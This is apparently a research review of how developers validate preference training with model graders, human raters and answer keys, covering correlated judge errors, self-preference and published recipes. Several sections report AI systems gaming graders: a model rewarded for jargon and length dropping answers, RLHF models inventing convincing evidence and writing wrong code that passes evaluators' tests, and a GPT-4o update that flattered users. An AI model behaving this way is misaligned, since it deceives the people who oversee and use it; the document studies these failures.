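Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

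Models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to share an error. But agreement also varied with the models. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with about 5.5 points more. On the Hugging Face data the order was reversed, with 6.6 points for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared architecture and 1.4 for accuracy.

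Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a measure that also accounts for the probabilities models give each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and judges favoured models similar to themselves. If that trend continues, using a stronger model as the second grader will reduce its errors, but the remaining errors will be more like the first grader's.

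Models also share mistakes when they act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

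The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the human majority didn't choose. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of second grader still matters.

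Choosing a second grader from a different model family may do little to stop both graders from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, so the figures may not apply exactly to written judgements. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models in different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

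The formula for shared errors explains why the benefit is small. Suppose again that both graders are wrong on 25% of pairs. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the share of the first grader's errors that the second exposes from 48% to about 56%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second grader that is wrong on only 10% of pairs raises that share to 71%. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the more accurate grader would expose 64%. For a developer who can't have both, a more accurate second grader is probably more useful than one from a different model family.

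### Self-preference

A common reason for using a second model is the worry that a grader favours its own writing. A grader may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so earlier studies counted only cases in which the grader's answer was worse according to an answer key or other models' verdicts.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this leaves out another explanation. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model, and asked the judge to compare again. They count self-preference as unfair only to the extent that the judge favors its own answer more than the substitute.

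They applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in those set-ups exceeded the control. On general instructions, for example, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave its own worse answer an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. GPT-4 preferred other models' worse news summaries to its own.

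The bias remained in some cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to have more remaining bias. For open-ended tasks, other language models labeled which answer was worse, so errors in those labels may have affected the results.

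Random guessing by a weak judge doesn't explain preference leakage in the same way. It would pull two judges' win rates towards 50% and so towards each other, but Li and colleagues found them far apart. Their result is compatible with Roytburg and colleagues' if shared style matters rather than authorship itself. For validation, Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that a second grader may be unreliable on the questions it can't answer itself. A grader of similar ability from another company will often struggle with the same questions.

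### When the second grader may be the worse one

If the first grader's score keeps rising during training while the second grader's score falls, the model may have learned to exploit the first grader. It is also possible that the model has improved and the second grader is less capable than the first and can't recognize the improvement.

Kim and colleagues found that this can happen when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of questions, one model on 90% and another on 50%. If the stronger of any two gets right everything the weaker one does, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge gives the models 76% and 68%, shrinking a real gap of 40 points to 8. Graders that compare two finished responses may do better, since recognising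 a good answer is often easier than producing one.

The second grader's weakness alone doesn't easily explain a falling score, however, because random errors make real progress look smaller but don't turn it into a decline. If the second grader's score falls by more than chance allows, either the responses have become worse or the second grader systematically underrates something that training has made more common. If the graders agreed about the starting model's responses and began to disagree only as training raised the first grader's score, exploitation of the first grader is the more plausible explanation, because training selected for the first grader's errors and not directly for the second's.

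Neither argument is a proof. Afrin and Shihab show that scores can't settle the question, no matter how many graders produce them. Their proof works like Xu and colleagues' proof about padded answers. If a response's quality rises and every grader's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. So when two graders disagree, the response could be good and underrated by one of them, or bad and overrated by the other. Two graders that agree could share an error of any size.

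Using a third model as the standard doesn't solve this, because that model's errors look like errors shared by all the others. If the average of several graders has an error variance of 0.2 and the standard's independent errors have a variance of 0.5, the average appears to have an error variance of 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove that two standards can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the graders' errors. In their test, two held-out models from different families gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the choice of standard could reverse the conclusion.

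Developers can sometimes detect an error without a third source by checking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim that it is greater. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. Across three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and contradictions alone could prove an error in at least 2% to 11%. Developers can run a similar check on preference pairs by showing each pair in both orders. This exposes a grader that always chooses the first response, but not one that consistently prefers padded answers.

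Reading the responses can also settle the clearest cases, as when Yang and colleagues found repeated headers and empty lists. For subtler changes, a developer can send the responses on which the graders disagree to human raters. But in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate classifier's errors on false claims. Human raters would never see the rest, or responses like those that fooled GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because both graders had approved them.

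## What human ratings and answer keys reveal

A developer can validate trained models without a model grader by having people rate the responses or, where questions have known answers, by counting how many each model gets right. Either method can expose an error that several model graders share. But people make systematic errors too, and answer keys exist only for some tasks.

### Human labels, simulated labels and one GPT-4 prompt

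Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human labels with two kinds of labels from language models. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on example responses, then had it write two responses to each of 10,000 instructions. Three labellers compared the responses:

- A group of 16 crowdworkers.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which were OpenAI models with varied prompts. To imitate human inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the pool's training labels.
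- One GPT-4 prompt, with the randomness in GPT-4's output switched off.

They trained a separate reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it in three ways, including best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each labeller then judged the models trained on its own labels by their win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They did not randomly flip any of the pool's judgements at this stage.

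With human labels and with the pool's labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as reward-model scores increased. With GPT-4's labels, win rates didn't fall. Best-of-1,024 sampling also looked much better than PPO when GPT-4 judged the outputs. When people did both the labelling and the judging, PPO had the higher win rate, 55.1% to 50.7%. A researcher who had run only the GPT-4 version would have wrongly chosen best-of-1,024 sampling over PPO and optimised for too long.

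Agreement with people did not predict this. The pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%), and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The labellers differed much more in variance, which Dubois and colleagues define as how often a single verdict differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred the PPO model trained on each set of labels to Davinci003. They preferred the starting model to Davinci003 44% of the time.

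| Source of the training labels | Variance | Win rate as optimisation continued, by the same source | Human win rate of the PPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Rose, then fell | 55% |
| Pool of 13, a quarter of labels flipped | 0.43 | Rose, then fell | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Did not fall | 50% |

Dubois and colleagues suggest that variability causes at least part of the decline, because inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. A further experiment with best-of-$n$ sampling supports this. Adding random flips to the GPT-4 prompt's labels caused a decline, and removing the flips from the pool's labels eliminated the decline there, although the 13 annotators still disagreed with one another. Flipping 25% of the labels caused a decline, but flipping 17.5% did not. Random flips have much the same effect as a smaller dataset, so this fits the earlier simulations,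 in which reward models trained on less data failed sooner.

By the pool's own verdicts, PPO on its labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human ratings showed no improvement, with 44% before training and 43% after. Random error can't explain the pool's ten-point gain, because its verdicts contained no flips at that stage. The more likely cause is a systematic difference between what the pool rewards and what people prefer, which the pool couldn't detect because it had also supplied the training labels.

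The same problem makes the GPT-4 result ambiguous. A consistent labeller is easy to imitate, so the reward model may have stayed accurate and the models may have kept improving. Or the models may have learned to exploit GPT-4's systematic errors, which GPT-4 would also have rewarded when judging them. Either would produce a win rate that never falls. Distinguishing these explanations would have required people to judge the GPT-4-trained models at several points during optimisation, but they judged only one, a PPO checkpoint from step 30. Its 50% win rate shows that some of the gain up to then was real, but doesn't show whether later checkpoints or best-of-1,024 sampling brought real gains.

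The simulated pool worked well for choosing between training methods. Its ranking of all the systems tested had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 when limited to the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. But they found that suitable settings did not carry over, and they settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute such differences partly to the scale of the reward models' scores, so the gap doesn't prove that the simulated labels were poor. Still, a developer who tunes on simulated labels and then trains on human ones may need to tune again.

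### An agent that tuned DPO by preference accuracy

*When does autoresearch need a human?*, a 2026 study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, comes closer to an ordinary tuning run. A Claude Opus 4.7 agent tuned DPO for SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had judged the responses. The agent edited the training script, trained for about ten minutes, and kept the change if preference accuracy rose on held-out pairs from the same dataset. GPT-4 had therefore labeled both the training and validation data.

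The agent had 50 attempts, five of which failed before it could act. An untrained model has a preference accuracy of exactly 0.500, because its margin is zero on every pair. The default settings scored 0.464. One run reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it, and its final choice scored 0.492. A researcher then asked the model behind the agent to review the 50 attempts and propose something new. It suggested using LoRA and training only on pairs in which GPT-4 had scored one response much higher than the other. This raised preference accuracy to 0.628, and doubling the rank of the LoRA matrices, which gives them more capacity, raised it to 0.648.

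Prolific then had 305 people compare five models' responses to 50 everyday prompts, such as requests for advice or a short poem. They gave 1,507 ratings without knowing which model wrote each response. The percentages in the table exclude ties. The last column shows each model's strength, estimated by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all ten pairings. A higher value means people preferred that language model more often.

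| Model | Preference accuracy | People preferred it to the untrained model (95% interval) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | – | 0.81 |
| Default DPO settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) | 0.86 |
| Agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) | 1.04 |
| LoRA, rank 32, filtered pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) | 1.17 |
| LoRA, rank 64, filtered pairs | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) | 1.11 |

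The rank-64 model has the highest preference accuracy, but human raters ranked the rank-32 model first overall. Prolific concludes that preference accuracy identifies a group of good models but is unreliable for ranking the best of them, where it measures agreement with GPT-4's preferences more than with human preferences.

The data hardly supports the second half of that conclusion. When people compared the top two models directly, they preferred the higher-scoring rank-64 model by 62 ratings to 57, with 31 ties, and the interval for its win rate runs from 43.2% to 60.9%. The fitted strengths favour the rank-32 model, but imply that people would choose it only about 51.3% of the time. If that is the selection loss from trusting GPT-4's labels, it is tiny. *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, Prolific's more detailed report on the same study, says that people's ratings statistically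 separate the two models, although its own table marks their comparison as noisy. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ratings change the decision.

Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between preference accuracy and human preference. The correlation is based on only four models, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two. A random ordering of four models would reach at least 0.80 one time in six. Including the untrained model lowers the correlation to 0.60, because it ranks third of five by preference accuracy and last by human preference.

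More surprisingly, people preferred the agent's final choice to the rank-64 model, by 67 ratings to 58, and it almost tied with the rank-32 model, at 62 to 65. A gap of 0.156 in preference accuracy therefore brought no visible advantage in these direct comparisons. This also casts doubt on the first half of Prolific's conclusion, although with so few ratings the rank-64 model could still be slightly better.

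One possible reason is that people rated different models from the ones that were scored. Prolific retrained each configuration on the full data for about an hour before collecting responses, whereas the scores came from the short runs. A configuration that does badly after ten minutes of training may do well after an hour, so some of the disagreement may come from training length rather than GPT-4's labels. The prompts also differed from those in UltraFeedback.

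The evidence is mixed for Prolific's explanation that the rank-64 model had become too much like GPT-4. Some people did complain about long or robotic responses. But when Prolific grouped the comments by theme, 181 praised detail and 155 praised structure, while 116 praised brevity. People also agreed with preference accuracy more when the length difference was larger. The higher-scoring model's responses averaged 1.39 times as long where people agreed with the score and 1.23 times as long where they didn't. Two of the published examples show errors more basic than style. Asked for a haiku about autumn, the rank-64 model kept repeating the same lines, and asked why ice floats, it wrote that the molecules speed up until they reach the speed of sound. These look like the failures of a very small model, and reading a few dozen responses would have revealed them.

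### A choice that people would have reversed

Human raters disagreed more clearly with a model judge in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), which tested whether a developer could manage with very few human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on 500 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, and used it to label about 50,000 more pairs. They then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 human labels or on random ones. A separate grader, Qwen2.5 14B, judged most of the comparisons. As a check, four people judged 250 pairs of responses from three of the set-ups.

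Galatolo and Beloucif report that people and the judge agreed on the direction of all six comparisons. Their tables are consistent with this for three of the four comparisons that used DPO. In the fourth, the human ratings were exactly even. For the two that used IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, the tables show that people and the judge disagreed on the direction once one separates wins from ties.

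| IPO model trained on the classifier's labels, compared with one trained on | Judge: wins, losses | People: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 human labels | 34.4%, 44.8% | 76.2%, 19.0% |
| Random labels | 28.2%, 53.8% | 52.6%, 26.3% |

A developer who followed the judge would have rejected the model that people preferred in both comparisons. The judge even favoured a model trained on random labels. The human samples were small, averaging roughly 40 pairs per comparison, so the second result could be partly luck, though the first is harder to explain that way. The judge hadn't labelled the training data, so neither result involves a shared grader, but they show that a separate model grader can also lead to a choice that people would reverse.

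### Checking against known answers

An answer key measures whether answers are correct without relying on anyone's taste. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used one to track a model as it learned from a deliberately bad grader. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right.

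The training score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The decline began early. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the training score was −0.350, −0.342 and −0.088, and accuracy against the answer key on a smaller set of 84 questions was 50%, 44% and 33%. Selecting among these three checkpoints by training score would pick step 45, the least accurate.

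The final figure of 7.2% mostly reflects missing answers rather than a collapse in legal reasoning. Before training, 90% of responses ended with an answer in the required form, and afterwards only 10.9% did. Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations. The model may have learned not to commit itself, since an evasive essay earned at least as high a reward. Or its answers may have been cut off. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, and responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses filled the whole limit. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

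The trained model was right on 65.7% of the 35 or so questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training. On the smaller set, it answered only five questions and got one right. It is therefore unclear whether its legal reasoning changed. The model was also close to guessing before training, so it had little legal reasoning to lose.

The experiment shows that an answer key can reveal a failure that the training score doesn't show. It provides little evidence about how often real graders cause such failures, because few developers would reward only citations and length. A simpler check, counting the responses that contain an answer, would also have caught this failure without a key.

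Answer keys also measure something narrower than the quality of a response. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% after full training, across several models and two preference-training methods. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so a developer who compared only the original and finished models would blame the wrong stage. The models also chose from a list of answers, which shows whether they can recognise the truth but not whether their own responses are accurate.

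### Disagreement and taste

Human raters often disagree with one another. In *AlpacaFarm*, one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, which is typical. Galatolo and Beloucif cite about 63% agreement for HH-RLHF. In Prolific's study, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 across the ten pairings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and both act mostly as random error.

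Human and simulated graders can share preferences that cause systematic error. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated graders. Preferring longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake, since they often contain more useful information. But if a reward model has learned from either group to overrate length, human validation may not reveal it. The same limit applied to Bai and colleagues' crowdworker ratings. In that study, best-of-16 sampling increased the average response from 278 to 570 characters.

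In one of the study's results, human raters gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO a win rate of 55.1% against Davinci003 and gave ChatGPT 52.9%. The simulated pool gave ChatGPT 61.4% and its own PPO model 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues find the human result surprising and think length is the likely reason, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. The 2.2-point difference in the human ratings is small enough to be chance. Still, the researchers had more faith in the model graders' ranking than in the human one.

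The way raters are selected can also make them less independent than they seem. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 candidates a test and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own judgements. During the project, they compared every crowdworker with GPT-4 and dropped one who agreed with it only about 50% of the time. That person may well have been guessing, and some filter like this is probably necessary. But removing raters because they disagree with a model leaves a group that agrees with it more. If GPT-4 is also the shared grader, the filter removes some of the disagreement that human validation is supposed to reveal.

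### When training makes wrong answers convincing

The most serious doubt about human validation is that a model trained to please people may become better at hiding its mistakes from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

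Wen and colleagues trained models with PPO in three set-ups. Two used QuALITY, one with a reward model trained on general chat preferences and the other with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The third used programming problems and rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

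People who hadn't taken part in the training then judged whether the models' answers were correct. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether an answer came from before or after training. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

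| Set-up | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. A developer who validated by human approval would have kept the trained model each time, believing it had improved.

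The evaluators were diligent. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY, and for programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained QuALITY models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

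A later replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY models had seen only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the passage at all, so they could reward only how an argument sounded, and the models being trained couldn't learn to be right.

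Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't consider this reward hacking, because accuracy didn't fall. It is still a problem for a developer choosing checkpoints, since the reward rose with almost no improvement in accuracy.

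Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They did find that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had been cut short. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. They reply that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions it.

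The replication weakens the claim that standard preference training teaches models to mislead people. But the human evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models they were given, even though they had the passages that the reward models lacked. The finding therefore seems to apply when the training grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the human validators have too little time to do so. These conditions could hold when a crowdworker has one minute to judge a long technical answer, but nobody has measured how common they are.

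How much time the evaluators had may matter more than their being human. The correct answers in QuALITY also came from people, in groups of three to five who had read the passages without a time limit.

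## What published recipes and released models show

Developers' reports on their own models show how they tune preference training when they aren't studying the grader itself. In many published recipes, one GPT-4 model labels the training pairs and another judges the results. Larger projects add benchmarks with answer keys and have people try out the models before release.

### From UltraFeedback to AlpacaEval 2

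UltraFeedback, the dataset in Prolific's study, is a common starting point. It has about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated four responses to each. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on training Llama 3.1 models to be assistants, describes an updated version of the procedure. Four models drawn at random from a pool respond to each prompt. GPT-4o then rates every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and the team draws the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

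Developers often compare the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, both usually judged by a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2's headline figure is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would beat a fixed baseline if their responses were equally long. *SP^2DPO* (2026) chose $\beta$ for its DPO baseline from three values by this win rate, which is also the paper's main measure of success. It therefore tuned and evaluated the DPO baseline on the same prompts. With only three values, this probably inflated the DPO baseline's score very little.

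*AdaDPO* (2026) compares its DPO variant with ordinary DPO at all 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, so it doesn't have to pick the best one. The variant did better in 13 of them by length-controlled win rate, but in only 9 by raw win rate, about what chance would give. Both counts use the same verdicts and differ only in the correction for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues' proof about padded answers applies here, because how much of the judge's preference for length is a mistake can't be determined from its verdicts alone. Whether the variant is clearly better or about equal therefore depends on an assumption about length.

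The labeller and the judge are sometimes the same. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a small Llama model on UltraFeedback and tracks the DPO loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. More often they are related, as when GPT-4 labels the pairs and a later GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also evaluates on AlpacaEval 2, but for its Gemma model it uses UltraFeedback relabelled by the reward model ArmoRM. The labeller and the judge are then different models, but they would still be related if ArmoRM had learned from GPT-4's ratings.

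Some recipes need no grader to read the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) pairs a small model's response with one from an even smaller model and marks the larger model's response as better. In an example from Geng and Lambert's *Research in the Wild* (2026), a Tulu 3 model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems fell to 70.3% after imitating a 3-billion-parameter model's responses. It rose to 81.5% after DPO trained it to prefer those responses to a 1-billion-parameter model's. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of models, labels part of its data with this rule and another part with GPT-4.1.

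| Recipe | What labelled the training pairs | What scored the trained models | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* | GPT-4 | Loss on held-out pairs that GPT-4 labelled | Same |
| *Tulu 3* | GPT-4o | Twelve scores, one of them from AlpacaEval | Related for one score |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Gemma model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2 | Different models |
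| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Relative size of the two models | Eleven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 | Different |
| *Olmo 3*, chat model | Relative size, and GPT-4.1 | A benchmark suite, then people trying the model | Partly related |

Larger models tend to write longer responses, so a rule that prefers the larger model's response usually prefers the longer one, an error it shares with model judges. In a fifth of the Olmo 3 pairs labelled by this rule, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the other. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by the GPT judge, it was at least 538 tokens longer. A model trained on the rule's labels could learn to write longer responses, and a GPT-4 judge could reward it for that length even though the judge played no part in the labelling.

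The Tulu 3 team tested how much the choice of labeller matters by having five models label the same 10,000 sets of UltraFeedback responses, then training a model on each set of labels. The AlpacaEval score was 20.6 with labels from either GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, 21.4 with GPT-4o mini, 21.5 with Llama 3.1 405B and 18.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. Labels from the GPT family gave no visible advantage over those from the larger Llama model. This is consistent with the weak preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured when a model only labelled responses.

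### Tulu 3's unseen benchmarks

The Tulu 3 team compared eleven configurations, all trained on UltraFeedback, to choose an algorithm and its settings. Their average benchmark scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, and only two beat the starting model's 55.7. The highest-scoring configuration used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, and it was trained for one epoch. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, this version scored 53.4 when trained for three epochs.

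In the labeller test, AlpacaEval was one of twelve scores in the average, and most of the others came from answer keys or automatic tests. An average like this limits the effect of a biased judge. If the judge overrated a configuration by 12 points, the configuration's average would rise by only one point.

But a developer can also overfit to a set of benchmarks, so the team kept a second set out of development and used it afterwards to check their decisions. For each skill, the table shows how much DPO changed the score of the supervised fine-tuned model on one benchmark from each set.

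| Skill | Development benchmark: 8B, 70B | Unseen benchmark: 8B, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.8, +4.4 | −0.7, +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −2.1, −0.9 | +5.6, +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +10.5, +8.6 | +0.7, −0.3 |
| Coding | −2.3, −0.5 | −2.0, +10.8 |
| Precise instructions | +8.3, +0.5 | +6.3, −0.4 |
| Average | +3.4, +2.4 | +2.0, +3.3 |

The gains carried over on average but almost vanished in mathematics. The team attributes this mainly to formatting. The development benchmark often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models had learned to use it everywhere. On the unseen benchmark, this interfered with their reasoning and with the software that extracted their answers.

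Most of the unseen benchmarks are new tasks with answer keys, so scores on them reveal little about a judge's preferences. The exception is HREF, a chat benchmark that the team built with prompts and reference answers written by people. They chose its judge by comparing several candidates' verdicts with human verdicts on responses from 16 models. Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts matched the human ones most often. The full procedure, which replaces the judge with a measure of text similarity for two of the eleven task types, matched the human majority 69.4% of the time, compared with 67% agreement between people.

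Tulu 3 ranked differently against other models on HREF than on AlpacaEval. The team suggests this is because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks. The change of judge could also have contributed, but the different ranking doesn't prove that the GPT judge had scored Tulu 3 too high. The HREF judge is one of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, and those models beat the Tulu 3 models of the same size on HREF.

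### How the Olmo 3 team tuned DPO

The Olmo 3 team trained for one epoch and varied the learning rate and the number of training pairs. They used the number of pairs as a form of early stopping, because more pairs eventually made the model worse. The best number depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics had not yet levelled off. Choosing the number by AlpacaEval alone would have left the model somewhat weaker at mathematics than it could have been.

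The team's attempt to update its training data shows how a GPT judge and answer keys can give different results. The team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and used newer models to write the responses. The last column of the table averages the other eight benchmarks in the comparison, which have answer keys or automatic checks.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
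|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| Previous dataset | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer responses, labelled by GPT-4.1 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak models included and the worst response rejected | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Labelled by model size only | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Both kinds combined | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The modernised data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points but lowered six of the other eight scores. The overall average barely changed, and the team concluded that the new data had brought no gain, although AlpacaEval 2 alone would have shown a large one. They suspected that the newer models were all so good that the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed, and making the rejected responses worse did reverse most of the losses.

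Pairs labelled by model size, without any GPT verdicts, raised the score almost as much (fifth row), which is evidence against attributing the 12.3-point gain to a GPT judge favouring GPT labels. Chat responses may have really improved while other skills got worse. Both kinds of label may instead have taught the model to favour length or style, which would also fit the numbers.

After running the benchmarks, the team tried the best checkpoints themselves on a set of questions, which they call vibe tests. For the chat model, they also compared training data with different limits on how much longer the preferred response could be than the rejected one. A limit of 100 tokens made the model's responses much shorter and lowered some benchmark scores, especially in mathematics. The team kept this model because testers nearly always preferred it to the ones with longer responses. It was also the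 better starting point for the later reinforcement learning.

Geng and Lambert recall a case from this work in which a model did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to its users to make up more of them. They traced the problem to length bias. The testers had noticed something that a dedicated benchmark had not detected, though Geng and Lambert give no figures, and such impressions depend on who is testing and what they ask.

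A second score, from a separate grader, also helped catch a problem during reinforcement learning. When the Olmo 3 team rewarded a model only for obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit, higher scores on those instructions went with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT judge. The team then mixed in other tasks, including chat prompts graded by a Qwen model, which kept both scores high.

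Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe open models from Swiss universities in *Apertus 1.5*, a report that includes an appendix on the choice of judge model. They released their preference pairs, the larger pool of annotated responses the pairs were drawn from, and a checkpoint from each stage of training after pretraining, so another researcher could relabel the pairs or judge the checkpoints with a separate grader. Nobody seems to have counted how many technical reports name their validation grader, so it is hard to say how common shared graders are among released models.

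### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

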